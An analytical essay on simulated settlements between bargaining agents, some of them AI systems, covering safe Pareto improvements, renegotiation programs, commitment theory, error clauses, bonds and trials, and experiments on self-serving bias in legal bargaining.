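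The theorem shows that a lack of information needn't stop agents from committing, but it also allows worse equilibria. It assumes a common prior, so it doesn't cover agents who would still disagree after sharing all their information.

A later discussion on the same forum gave a good reason to sign before the simulation runs. Suppose Alice thinks her army is far stronger than Bob's, and a trusted third party reports that Bob would win half the time. Alice can infer that he has a secret weapon, and if she is still free to fight, she can look for a defence first. If they have already signed a treaty covering every possible result, she still learns about the weapon, but she has to accept a settlement that reflects the advantage it would have given Bob in a war.

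Another participant worked out a game in which Alice would rather not sign. The winner of a war takes 20 from the loser and spends 2 on the fighting. Half the time Bob has a secret weapon that gives him an even chance of winning, and otherwise Alice is certain to win. Arbitration gives her 20 if he has no weapon and nothing if he has one, so it is worth 10 to her on average. But she can instead spend 3 to remove the weakness his weapon exploits, then fight and win, which leaves her with 15. Agents are therefore more likely to sign if neither can easily prepare for war first.

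### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) study a more general form of the idea. People who delegate a game to representatives usually can't predict how the representatives will play it. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether these people can change their instructions so that all of them are certain to do at least as well as before. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and a safe one does this however the representatives would have played.

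Simulated conflict is one of two main examples of safe Pareto improvements in the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 20 April 2026). The agents commit to bargain exactly as they would have done anyway but, if they fail to agree, to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The other example is a surrogate goal, a new goal that an agent gives its successor so that anyone who wants to threaten the successor will threaten that goal instead of the original one. Neither example requires the agents to agree on what a fair division would be.

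### A renegotiation program, line by line

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how an agent could implement such an improvement in code. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. A renegotiation program has two parts. One is a default program, which is whatever the player would have submitted otherwise. The other is a renegotiation function, a rule that replaces bad outcomes with outcomes that are at least as good for both players. A's program runs as follows:

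1. Check whether B's program is also a renegotiation program.
2. If it is, work out the default outcome, which is what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply A's renegotiation function and B's to that outcome, and compare the results.
4. If the results match, play A's part in the new outcome.
5. If they differ, play A's part in the default outcome.
6. If B's program is not a renegotiation program, run A's default program against it.

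Suppose A and B have even odds of winning, each loses 0.05 of the prize's value by fighting, and both default programs demand 0.60 of the prize and fight if refused. By default they fight a war worth 0.45 to each agent. If both functions replace war with a simulated settlement, each agent can expect 0.50. If B's program has no such function, A fights the war it would have fought anyway.

Honouring the result of a simulated war adds a step that the formal model doesn't contain. In the model, both players know what every outcome is worth to each of them, and the program finishes by making its move. With a simulator, the program has to wait for the result and then hand over the prize. Before the handover, A knows the result and may still have an army, so the commitment is only as reliable as the program's control over everything A could fight with.

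A simulated war can also leave an agent worse off than a real one would. If the simulator always picked the side that would have won the real war, both agents would be better off in every case, because they would have the same winner without the damage. A simulator that makes mistakes is better than war only on average, and only for an agent that trusts it. If A expects the verdict to understate its chance of winning by 0.10, it expects 0.40 from the settlement and 0.45 from war, so it won't sign. A commitment can therefore deal with doubts about the model that arise after signing, but strong doubts beforehand prevent the agents from making one.

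### When each agent prefers to join

An agent might gain if everyone joins but still prefer to stay out. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding renegotiation to a program never lowers its owner's expected payoff. If the rival's program renegotiates to the same outcome, the owner does at least as well as it would have without renegotiation, and otherwise the owner's payoff is unchanged.

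The argument requires each agent to be certain that its rival won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If the rival ends up not renegotiating, it must treat the agent's new program exactly as it would have treated the agent's default program. DiGiovanni and colleagues find this plausible because the new program treats such a rival the same way the default would. They also assume that the agents submit their programs at the same time and can read each other's code precisely.

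The two functions must also produce the same outcome, which could bring back the dispute over how heavily the simulator should count drones. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the rival's program. If the sets overlap, the programs pick an outcome from the overlap, choosing one that can't be swapped for another there that is better for both agents. They prove that, under further assumptions about punishment, agents have no reason to avoid programs that together guarantee each agent a minimum payoff. That minimum is the lowest payoff the agent would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one that wastes nothing.

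If A and B can divide a prize in any way, this guarantee ensures only that each does no worse than if it had surrendered, because the worst efficient outcome for either agent is the one in which the other gets everything. The guarantee is useful if war would be worse than surrender. For example, if fighting reduced each agent's payoff by 0.70, a war at even odds would be worth −0.20 to each, while the guarantee would ensure each at least 0. But a war worth 0.45 to each is already better than surrender, so the theorem doesn't ensure that they will replace it with a simulation.

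The proof also needs repair. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda acknowledges that the program offers its fallback outcome unconditionally, so a rival has little to lose by bargaining harder. The likely remedy is to offer the fallback only to rivals that don't exploit it, but DiGiovanni had not yet confirmed that this works formally.

### Whether cheaper conflict encourages higher demands

Like insurance, a simulated settlement can make people careless, because it protects them if they fail to agree. Suppose A and B again have even odds and B is sure to accept an even split, but A is thinking of demanding 0.70. If B's refusal would lead to a real war worth 0.45 to A, the higher demand is better for A only if B has more than a 20% chance of giving in. If it would lead to a simulated war worth 0.50, the higher demand is better if B has any chance of giving in. More disputes then reach the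 simulator, and each one produces a verdict that somebody may want to reject.

The agenda contains two conditions meant to keep an agent's demands from rising. Under participation independence, A makes the same demand whether or not B takes part in the scheme, so B has nothing to lose by joining. Foreknowledge independence is stricter, and requires A to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that B would stay out.

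The difference matters if A expects most of its rivals to join. A might then demand 0.70 from everyone, which satisfies participation independence. But if A would have demanded only 0.50 had it known that B wouldn't join, it has made a real war with B more likely. DiGiovanni leaves open which condition a rival would insist on. In the 2024 model, agents choose their programs independently, and a renegotiation program demands the same of every rival as its default would, so participation independence holds automatically.

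Agents may also stay out to signal aggressiveness, an obstacle listed in a later post that the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises. An agent can also make a conflicting commitment first. If A has already locked its successor into refusing any share below 0.50, the successor can't honour a verdict of 0.30. The agenda describes a similar danger, in which two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% before either can see that the other has done the same.

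### Whether an agent has reason to honour a verdict it thinks is wrong

Suppose A has signed, the verdict gives it 0.30, and A now puts its chance of winning a fight at 0.45. With a cost of 0.05, fighting is worth 0.40 to A, which is 0.10 more than the verdict gives it. If A has handed its weapons to a program that will obey the verdict, its opinion makes no difference. If A has instead left a deposit with a third party, which it forfeits by reneging, a deposit of at least 0.10 is enough to hold it to the verdict.

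A deposit widens the range of verdicts that both agents would honour, just as a higher cost of fighting does. Without deposits, the agents with priors of 0.6 and 0.4 who gave the verdict half the weight would both honour only a verdict of 0.50. If each deposits 0.05 of the prize's value, both would honour any verdict from 0.40 to 0.60. If each deposits a quarter of the prize's value, both would honour every possible verdict.

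Between great powers, there may be nobody to hold the deposit. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. Once one side is confident that it could take nearly everything, sanctions and a damaged reputation are unlikely to stop it. Forethought suggests AI systems that enforce the terms even against the party that built them, or a jointly built enforcer with its own military force. Each side would still have to check that the other's system worked this way. Some promises may be easier to secure. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments whose breach others can detect afterwards. An attack after a verdict would usually be easy to detect,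 but detection deters an agent only if a breach has consequences for it.

In the harder case, A could still fight and would face no penalty. On one view, only A's present beliefs and options count. Fighting is worth 0.40 and honouring the verdict is worth 0.30, and A's earlier decision to sign doesn't change either number. A commenter on LessWrong compared such commitments to a child's resolution to spend all its future money on comic books, which the adult will ignore. An agent that reasons this way can foresee that it will renege. A rival that understands the agent can foresee this too, and won't rely on its signature.

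Defenders of resolute choice disagree. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that it can be rational to carry out a plan because one adopted it, even when one would otherwise choose differently. Before the run, A expected to avoid a loss of 0.05 by settling instead of fighting. If B signs only with agents that will honour the result, then being such an agent is worth that 0.05 to A. An agent that reconsiders at every step can't get this benefit.

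Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, reaches a similar conclusion. An updateless agent follows whichever policy, covering everything it might observe, would have been best according to its prior. A verdict of 0.30 is one of the results the policy covers, so A accepts it for the sake of the cases in which the verdict would have been 0.80. Unlike a resolute agent, an updateless agent doesn't need to have made a plan, so it might honour a verdict it never agreed to accept if a policy of honouring such verdicts would have been best.

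In both arguments, the benefit comes from how B responds to A's policy. If B can't tell whether A will keep its word and signs anyway, A's best policy, even by its prior, is to sign and renege whenever fighting looks better. Updateless reasoning favours honesty only if B's decision depends on what A would do, for instance because B can read A's code. Resolute choice has the same weakness if its only justification is that resolute agents do better.

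DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, treats a resolution to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment, and doesn't assume that agents will converge on any particular decision theory. This seems right for simulated settlements, because B needs evidence that A will still reason updatelessly after a bad verdict, and that evidence is no easier to get than evidence of any other commitment.

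Another difficulty is that A may discover something it had never considered. When it signed, it may have accepted that one verdict in ten would contain a serious error. If it later finds such an error, its plan allowed for it, and a resolute agent should comply. If it finds that B tampered with the simulator, it can reasonably say that it never agreed to this. Many discoveries will fall between these cases, and an agent with limited computing power can't have planned for all of them. But every loser has a motive to call its discovery unforeseen, so a rival can't rely much on a resolution that lapses whenever the agent is surprised.

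### Strict binding or an error clause

The agents could instead write an exception into the agreement. Forethought suggests that parties could agree to void a deal if a future AI model, chosen in advance, finds that they conceived it badly. The model would have to distinguish a mistake that existed when they signed from regret at having lost, as courts must in contract law. In a simulated settlement, the clause would release an agent from a verdict that contained a serious error.

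Suppose the agreement has such a clause but no reliable way to test whether a claim of error is true, so every dispute ends in a fight. For illustration, assume that 10% of verdicts contain a serious error, that the losing agent disputes 90% of those and 30% of the sound ones, and that each fight costs 0.10 in total.

| Verdict | Share of all verdicts | Share that ends in a dispute | Average waste |
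|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously wrong | 10% | 9% | 0.009 |
| Sound | 90% | 27% | 0.027 |
| Total | 100% | 36% | 0.036 |

Three quarters of the fights are over sound verdicts, because sound verdicts are much more common than unsound ones. Under strict binding, there are no fights. An error that moves 0.20 from A to B is unfair to A but wastes nothing. If errors are equally likely to favour either agent, neither expects to lose by them, and each saves 0.018 on average by leaving out the clause. Two risk-neutral agents should therefore both prefer strict binding when they sign, although one of them may regret it later.

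Risk aversion can change this. Forethought considers parties that value each tenfold increase in resources equally. Such a party would value a certain 100 units as much as an even chance of 10,000 units or 1 unit. Suppose A and B have preferences like this, own nothing but their share of the prize, and should each receive half, and that a fight ends in the correct division after each has lost 0.05 of the prize. By my calculation, they prefer the error clause only if a serious error moves more than about 0.38 of the prize, which would cut the loser's share from 0.50 to 0.12. If the winner of a fight takes everything, risk aversion counts against the clause, because a fight is a bigger gamble than a faulty verdict.

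The calculation also changes if the agents know which side the errors favour. If every serious error takes 0.30 from A and gives it to B, A loses 0.03 on average under strict binding but only 0.021 under the clause, so it prefers the clause. But B would lose 0.015 under the clause, which brings the combined loss to 0.036. Both do better than under the clause if they bind themselves strictly and add 0.03 to A's share in advance. The clause makes sense for A only if B refuses to make that correction, or if nobody can estimate the size of the errors.

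The risk of a ruinous loss is the strongest reason for an exception. Suppose one verdict in a hundred is so wrong that it would destroy A, and the clause prevents 90% of these disasters. The clause lowers A's average payoff by 0.018 of the prize, so it is worth having if A's destruction would be more than twice as bad for it as losing the whole prize. This assumes that A would survive the fight, which it may not. A guaranteed minimum share would protect A without any dispute. Forethought proposes a similar limit for private deals, which might let people stake no more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources.

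These figures leave out what the agents would spend on tampering with the simulator and guarding it under strict binding. If no error can void a verdict, each agent has a reason to cause errors in its own favour, and its rival has to guard against them. The saving of 0.036 disappears if the two agents together spend that much. The agents could reduce this spending by agreeing to void a verdict only for proven tampering. A would then still be bound by a verdict that rested on an honest mistake about its drones, however sure it was of the mistake, but not if it could prove that B had altered the simulation.

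## Whether a claim of error can be told from a bargaining move

An agent that has just received a bad verdict would like a larger share whether or not the simulation was wrong, so B learns little when A says it was wrong. Two of the four positions depend on B being able to learn more. Exchanging beliefs ends a dispute only if agents report their beliefs honestly, and an error clause is safe only if false claims usually fail. Strict binding avoids the problem because the settlement stands whatever the objection, even if the objection is correct.

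### What an agent gains by pretending to disagree

Suppose nobody is sure whether A's drones can get past B's jammer. Both agents accept that A would win a war with probability 0.42 if the drones work and 0.22 if they don't. The simulation uses a 40% chance that they work, which puts A's chance of winning at 0.30. Fighting reduces each agent's payoff by 0.05. A now says that the drones have an 80% chance of working, which would raise A's chance of winning to 0.38.

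If A means this, it values fighting at 0.33 and will reject a share of 0.30. B may think A is wrong and still prefer to give up another 0.03, because it would lose 0.05 by fighting. An agent that privately accepts the verdict can therefore gain 0.03 by making the same objection. If B refuses, the agent can drop the objection and keep its 0.30, so it loses nothing by trying.

Suppose B trusts the simulation whatever A says. If B concedes, it keeps 0.67. If it refuses, it keeps 0.70 when A is bluffing and gets a war worth 0.65 when A is sincere. B does better by conceding only if it thinks the chance that A is sincere is above 60%, and in that case bluffers take 0.03 from B. Bluffing also harms sincere objectors, because when B thinks the chance is below 60%, it refuses everyone and they go to war, even though both sides would have preferred a settlement giving A 0.34.

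B's decision here depends on whether A will fight, not on whether the drones work. Refusing an agent that is honestly mistaken is just as dangerous as refusing one that is right.

### How many objections are right

At the dispute rates used earlier to compare strict binding with an error clause, only 9 of every 36 disputes concern a serious error. An objection is still evidence of a serious error, raising its probability from 10% to 25%, but B would be right to doubt most objections.

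The proportion improves quickly if false disputes become costly enough to discourage.

| Sound verdicts disputed | Wrong verdicts disputed | Disputes per 100 verdicts | Disputes that concern a real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 36 | 25% |
| 10% | 90% | 18 | 50% |
| 5% | 90% | 13.5 | 67% |
| 1% | 90% | 9.9 | 91% |
| 5% | 50% | 9.5 | 53% |

In the last row, the cost also deters many agents with good objections, so the remaining disputes are less reliable than in the third row and half of the serious errors go uncorrected.

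No penalty for lying will eliminate every false dispute, because some of the agents that make them believe what they say. If 10 of the 30 percentage points in the first row come from honest mistakes, deterring every bluffer raises the share of disputes that concern a real error to only 50%. A more accurate simulator also makes objections less credible. If only 2% of verdicts were seriously wrong and agents disputed verdicts at the original rates, about 6% of disputes would concern a real error.

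### What no dispute procedure can guarantee

The agents could try to solve this with a better procedure, such as an appeals panel or several rounds of talks, but Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), prove a limit on what any procedure can do. They assume that each side may have private information about its strength, that this information affects payoffs only if there is a war, and that either side can always reject a settlement and fight.

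Their proof uses a theorem called the revelation principle to cover every possible procedure. Whatever the agents do in a complicated negotiation, the same outcome would result from a simpler procedure in which each agent only reports its private information and the rules give it no reason to lie. So if no procedure of this simple kind guarantees peace, no procedure does.

Suppose A knows whether its drones work and B doesn't. If a procedure never ends in war, an A with useless drones can say whatever an A with working drones would say and get the same share at no risk. So A must expect the same share in both cases. With working drones, A accepts no share below 0.37. B puts A's average chance at 0.30, so it won't give A more than 0.35. No share satisfies both, so every procedure the agents could invent carries some risk of war.

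The general condition compares the cost of fighting with how much the agents' private information could matter. The second quantity is the chance of winning that the strongest possible A has against an average B, minus the chance that an average A has against the strongest possible B. Some procedure guarantees peace if and only if the agents' combined cost of fighting is at least this difference. B has no private information in the drone example, so the difference is 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12. The combined cost is only 0.10, so no procedure guarantees peace. If each agent also had to forfeit a deposit of 0.01 for attacking, giving A a fixed share of 0.36 would always keep the peace. Fey and Ramsay point out that a third party could instead cover the shortfall with a subsidy, which here would be 0.02.

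The difference is often larger when both agents have secrets. In the earlier example, two countries might each be strong or weak, and a strong one beats a weak one 80% of the time. The difference there is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, so fighting would have to destroy 30% of the prize before any procedure could guarantee peace.

Even then, a procedure that always prevents war has to ignore what A says about its drones. Fey and Ramsay show that strong agents can expect to do better than weak ones only if the procedure carries some risk of war, because that risk stops weak agents from copying them. As long as the claims can't be checked and the agents remain free to fight, the designer has to choose between a procedure in which objections don't affect the average settlement and one in which they sometimes lead to war.

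Private information about costs causes less trouble. Fey and Ramsay show that if both agents accept the odds, and A claims only that it minds losses less than B thinks, giving each side a share equal to its chance of winning always prevents war. The share form does this when the verdict is undisputed. A dispute procedure can therefore safely exclude claims about resolve and consider only claims about who would win.

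The theorem assumes that A's strength makes no difference to A's payoff in peace, which suggests that a useful test has to make it matter. If the agents can make A's share depend on whether the drones work, an A with useless drones can no longer get the same result by making the same claim.

### Faults and reruns

The simplest test is for A to point to a fault that B can check. If the simulation used the wrong range for A's drones, both agents can compare the number in the code with the drones' specifications. This proves that the fault exists, but not that correcting it would change the verdict much. It also doesn't prove that the simulation was biased against A, because A chooses which faults to show. Suppose the inputs contain twenty errors, each worth 0.01, with ten favouring A and ten favouring B. The errors cancel out, so the verdict is right, but A can make it look 0.10 too low by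 reporting only the ten that hurt it. An agent with a weak case can't invent a fault in code that both can read, but it can look wronged by searching only for faults that hurt it. B then has to search too, or the agents have to let someone else audit a random sample of inputs.

B can also learn something when A offers no proof. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, review a result known as unravelling. If everyone knows that a strong agent could prove its strength without effort or loss, a strong agent will do so, and others will conclude that an agent offering no proof is weak. By this reasoning, if A alleges a fault that it could easily demonstrate but doesn't, B should give the claim little weight. The inference is weaker if proof would take a lot of time or resources, if A may be unable to provide it, or if the evidence would also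 expose something A needs to hide.

The agents can also rerun the simulation with one agreed change, such as a higher chance that the drones work, to measure how much the disputed assumption matters. If the verdict moves from 0.30 to 0.31, the difference is too small to fight over, and an honest agent may drop the objection. If it moves to 0.38, the assumption matters, but the agents still don't know which value for it is right.

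Reruns are easy to abuse if A can try many changes and report the best one. When a simulation consists of 100 random runs, the fraction that A wins typically varies by about 0.046 by chance. If A tries twenty changes that make no real difference, the best result will on average seem to raise its chance of winning by almost 0.09. More runs reduce this effect, and so does requiring A to name the change in advance. But an agent with its own copy of the simulator can search privately first and then name a change it knows will help. A weak agent can therefore imitate a strong one unless the agents also have independent evidence for the new value.

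### Bonds and bets

The agents could require A to post a bond that it loses if its claim fails. Suppose an examiner upholds 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and an upheld claim raises A's share from 0.30 to 0.38. A false claim then benefits A on average only if the bond is below 0.02, while a true claim does so as long as the bond is below 0.32. Any bond between these amounts deters bluffers without deterring agents that know they are right.

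Whether a bond can separate true claims of error from false ones depends on the examiner. If the examiner upholds half of all claims whether they are true or not, true and false claims are equally likely to succeed, and no bond can separate them. A bond can therefore only supplement some other test. By itself, it shows that A expects to win before this examiner, which isn't quite the same as believing its own objection. An honestly mistaken agent will also post a bond. If the bond goes to B when the claim fails, B gains a motive to interfere with the examination.

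A bet on an intermediate prediction needs no examiner, as long as the agents can observe the result without a war. For example, A and B could bet on whether the drones will get past the jammer in a trial. Suppose each stakes 0.05 at even odds. If A believes the chance of success is 80%, it expects to gain 0.03. If A privately accepts the simulation's 40%, it expects to lose 0.01, but it still comes out ahead if its show of confidence persuades B to concede 0.03 of the prize. The stake would have to be above 0.15 to deter this bluff. A weak agent risks little by making a small bet, particularly compared with a large prize.

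A bet can also fall through for good reasons, because a willingness to bet is evidence, as in the no-trade theorem. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) shows that if two people share a prior, discussing a proposed bet eventually makes it unacceptable. So if B withdraws after A eagerly accepts, B may have learned that the drones are better than it thought. In that case the offer has served its purpose without anyone winning money. If both agents still want the bet after a long and honest discussion, they probably started from different priors.

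It may be better to make the settlement depend on the disputed fact. Suppose A receives 0.42 if the drones pass a decisive trial and 0.22 if they fail. B, which expects them to pass 40% of the time, expects to give up 0.30 on average. If A sincerely puts the chance at 80%, it expects to receive 0.38. If A agrees with B, it expects 0.30, so it gains nothing by pretending to disagree. Once the result is known, each agent's share matches the odds that both now accept, so neither gains by fighting.

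De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, study agreements of this type, where private information becomes public or verifiable by the time the parties carry out the deal. They describe equilibria in which the parties always reach agreement. A dispute about a jammer meets the condition because the agents can test the jammer, but a dispute about who would win the war does not, because the answer never becomes public if they settle. The contract above also works only because A and B already agree on how working drones would affect A's chances.

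### A limited real trial

Fighting a small part of a war provides the closest thing to direct evidence about how the whole war would go. In *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, Slantchev (2003) distinguishes between the information states get from negotiations, where they can manipulate their behavior, and the information they get from battles, whose results they can't manipulate. A weak agent can demand as much as a strong one, but it can't win a skirmish just by choosing to.

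A can still pass a trial by luck if its drones don't work. Suppose it wins each skirmish with probability 0.6 if they work and 0.4 if they don't, and the agents accept its objection if it wins most of the skirmishes. With useless drones, A passes 35% of the time with three skirmishes, 17% with 21 and about 2% with 101. A convincing trial may therefore have to be large, and at some point it does as much damage as the war it was meant to avoid. A can also improve its results by sending only its best drones and crews, so a weak agent may be able to imitate a strong one for a short time. Slantchev argues that a weak state can gain from a short war followed by a settlement if its stronger opponent slightly overestimates its strength.

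A trial can make war more likely even if nobody manipulates it. In *Learning to Fight* (Fey, 2015), one country makes a final offer to another that knows the true odds of winning a war. The first country starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely to be its chance of winning. It then sees a single skirmish, where the probability of good news equals its real chance of winning the war. If the two countries' costs of war add up to 0.10, the risk of war is 90% without the skirmish, 96% after bad news and about 82% after good news.

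Either result of the skirmish makes the first country less uncertain. If each side's cost is 0.05, bad news leads it to lower its demand from 0.95 to 0.85. But its opponent is now likely to be stronger than it seemed, and the lower demand doesn't fully make up for this, so the risk of war rises. Averaged over both results, the skirmish reduces the risk by only about one percentage point. Fey shows that bad news raises the risk whenever the combined costs are below a quarter of the prize. Good news can raise it when they are above three quarters, because the first country then demands too much. Enough evidence would remove the uncertainty and with it the risk of war, but a short trial may not provide enough.

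This problem comes from letting one agent choose a new offer after the trial. The settlement that gives 0.42 or 0.22 avoids it by fixing both shares in advance. Agents that want to use a trial should therefore agree on what each result will mean before they see any results.

### Showing evidence only to a rival that has bound itself

Suppose A has a log of its drone trials that would persuade B that the drones have an 80% chance of working. B would then accept a share of 0.38 for A. But the log also shows which frequencies the drones use, so B could retune its jammer and cut A's chance of winning to 0.22. A has an honest objection and good evidence for it, but it can't safely show B the evidence, so B can't tell the objection from a bluff.

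Conditional disclosure, which protected the strong country's weak point in the earlier war example, is meant for such cases. A's program reveals the log only if B's program has committed to paying the share the log supports and leaving the jammer alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton compare the scheme with earlier work by the economist Françoise Forges, in which agents can make conditional commitments but can't verify each other's private information. In that setting, a weak country would claim the strong country's terms, so the efficient agreement fails. Verified disclosure prevents this because a weak country can't show that it has a strong army.

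This makes conditional disclosure the hardest test for a weak agent to imitate, but only if A can't forge the log. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that whatever an agent discloses is true. They also note that agents don't need to make disclosure conditional if they can separate the evidence from the secret. If a device that both agents trust could read the log and report only how likely the drones are to work, A could disclose that figure to anyone.

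A's program discloses only if B's would cooperate, and B's program checks the same thing about A's, so the two could check each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having each program disclose and cooperate unconditionally with a small probability. This ends the chain of checks but lets a rival exploit the program slightly. If the probability is 1%, their bound limits the rival's gain to at most about 2% of the largest payoff available to anyone in the game.

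Reading another agent's code could reveal its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both agents in a secure box, where they can inspect each other fully but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what the agents' commitments would do and what they permit each other to learn. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

B would still need to know that the code in the box is the code that controls A's forces. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that no human institution or AI system had the transparency and commitment ability their scheme needs, and they warned that agents from different developers might be unable to read each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that having to reveal strategies or source code may be impractical. For now, a sealed test of one disputed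 component seems more realistic than full mutual inspection.

### Disputes that no test reaches

Suppose B has read the log, the drones have passed every trial, and both agents are now certain that the drones work. A thinks working drones give it a 0.55 chance of winning the war, but B still puts A's chance at 0.42. They have the same evidence, but A gives more weight to results from a test range than B does.

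A can't point to a fault in the code, and a rerun would only show that counting drones more heavily favours A, which both agents already know. An examiner would have to rely on its own view of how closely test ranges resemble wars, so a bond would measure A's guess about how the examiner would rule. The agents can't bet on the next trial because they both expect the drones to pass. A larger trial would help only if they predicted different results.

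B might still find out whether A is sincere by asking it to accept the same weight on drones in all their future disputes, including those in which B has the better drones. A bluffer would hesitate if it expected many such disputes. But if A expects to have the better drones for years, it would agree even if it were bluffing, so this test is weak for the agents most likely to make the claim.

If B becomes convinced that A is sincere, it learns that A will fight rather than accept less than 0.50. B would rather fight than let A have more than 0.47, so no division is acceptable to both. They could have closed the gap by each making a deposit of 0.015, to be forfeited by whichever of them attacked, but they would have had to make the deposits before A had a reason to refuse.

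## What people and states do with verdicts against them

People with the same evidence can disagree just because they are on different sides. In 1993, George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and two colleagues showed this by giving students a lawsuit to read and assigning each of them a side. The setup resembles a simulated settlement because a neutral judge had already chosen a figure that would apply if the two sides couldn't agree.

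### Predicting a judge's award

*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes an experiment in which eighty undergraduates and eighty law students read the same 27 pages about a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000. Each student privately predicted the judge's award and named a fair settlement. Each plaintiff then had half an hour to reach a deal with a defendant. If they failed, the defendant had to pay the judge's award of $30,560, and both had to pay legal costs. Every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar.

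Students playing the plaintiff predicted an award $14,527 higher than students playing the defendant did, a gap of almost half the actual award. They also put a fair settlement $17,709 higher. Students remembered more of the arguments that favoured their own side. Pairs whose predictions were further apart took longer to settle and more often failed to reach a settlement.

This is evidence that disputes can continue even when both sides have the same information, but different priors didn't cause this one. The experimenters assigned the sides at random, so plaintiffs and defendants should have started with similar beliefs on average. They disagreed because they read the file differently. Fey and Ramsay proved that biased reasoning can be formally equivalent to different priors, so the two may affect a settlement in much the same way, although biased reasoning may be easier to correct.

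The experiment also casts doubt on the survival band as a description of people. According to the band, agents should tolerate larger disagreements when conflict costs more. McAdams (1998), a review of experiments in law and economics, reports that varying the legal costs did not significantly change how often the students settled. An earlier experiment by Linda Stanley and Don Coursey also did not find the expected effect. One explanation is that people refuse deals they consider unfair, and legal costs don't affect how much compensation they think the injury deserves.

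The timing of the costs may matter too. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) used the same lawsuit with 49 pairs of business students. The two sides made sealed offers every five minutes, and each lost $5,000 whenever the offers didn't overlap. Before negotiating, about half the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

| | Ordinary pairs | Pairs that listed weaknesses |
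|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Average gap between predicted awards | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Autor's lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) put the maximum legal cost under these rules at $25,000 for each side. Settling in the first round therefore saved a pair $50,000, more than twice the average gap in the ordinary pairs, so nearly every pair should have found a deal that both sides preferred to the judge's ruling. But the saving fell by $10,000 with every failed round. By the fourth round it was $20,000, too little to cover that average gap. The pairs that never settled were $41,800 apart on average, a gap that the saving covered only in the first round.

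The same could happen to A and B if a fight does its damage gradually. An agent that has already suffered most of the damage has less to gain from stopping. The prospect of losses that would have led it to accept the verdict at the start may no longer be enough a month into the fighting.

These experiments test what people believe before the verdict. The results help explain why both sides might expect to do well from a simulation, and why one of them will be disappointed. They don't show how often the disappointed side would fight, because the students couldn't reject the judge's award, which the experimenters imposed on any pair that failed to settle.

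### Reading the file before taking a side

In 1995, Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues changed when the students learned their side. McAdams reports that 72% of pairs settled when students knew their side before they read the file, and 94% settled when they learned it only afterward. The second group made their predictions before they knew their side, so those predictions had no reason to differ by side. Their higher settlement rate is more informative than their predictions, because they did know their side when they bargained. Autor suggests that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate one has already made.

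The effect may be smaller than the original experiment suggested. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their side first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis that included the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still consider the replication a success, and found that the effect of knowing one's side worked entirely through the weight people gave to arguments that helped them.

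The 1995 researchers suggested that giving both sides more information could make settlement less likely. Stanley and Coursey found the opposite when a coloured chip drawn from an urn decided the simulated trial. Pairs who could sample more chips beforehand settled more often. The two results are compatible if the kind of information matters. Each side can find something to emphasise in 27 pages of conflicting testimony, but a sample of chips is hard to read in one's own favour. A simulator's output is more like the chips and its assumptions more like the testimony, so showing A and B another thousand runs may be safer than giving them a long report on how the simulator treats drones.

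Ideally, A and B would judge the simulator before they knew which of its assumptions would help them. People can rarely do this because they usually know their own side from the start. A software agent might manage it by removing the names from the file and asking a fresh copy of itself to judge the model. This would work only if the copy couldn't guess its side from the details. If the file describes A's drones, A's copy will probably recognise them.

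### Whether people can correct for their own side

Advocates quickly become biased toward the side they argue. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had law students argue or judge a mock Supreme Court case and then predict the real outcome. In a sample of 391 students, more than half of those who had argued for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued for the other side. Students who had played the judge fell in between. Most students had received their roles less than an hour earlier. In two of the semesters, half the students saw a reminder to answer as neutral observers, but it had no detectable effect.

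Warning people about the bias doesn't work either. Babcock and colleagues report that disputants who had learned about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. Likewise, an agent warned that losers tend to blame the model might become more suspicious of its rival's complaints without becoming less confident in its own.

Paying people for accuracy also seems to do little to reduce the bias. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner, who offered people in the role of prosecutor or defence counsel 100 euros for an accurate prediction and still found the bias. This suggests that the participants believed their predictions. If so, bonds and bets would not stop many unfounded claims of error.

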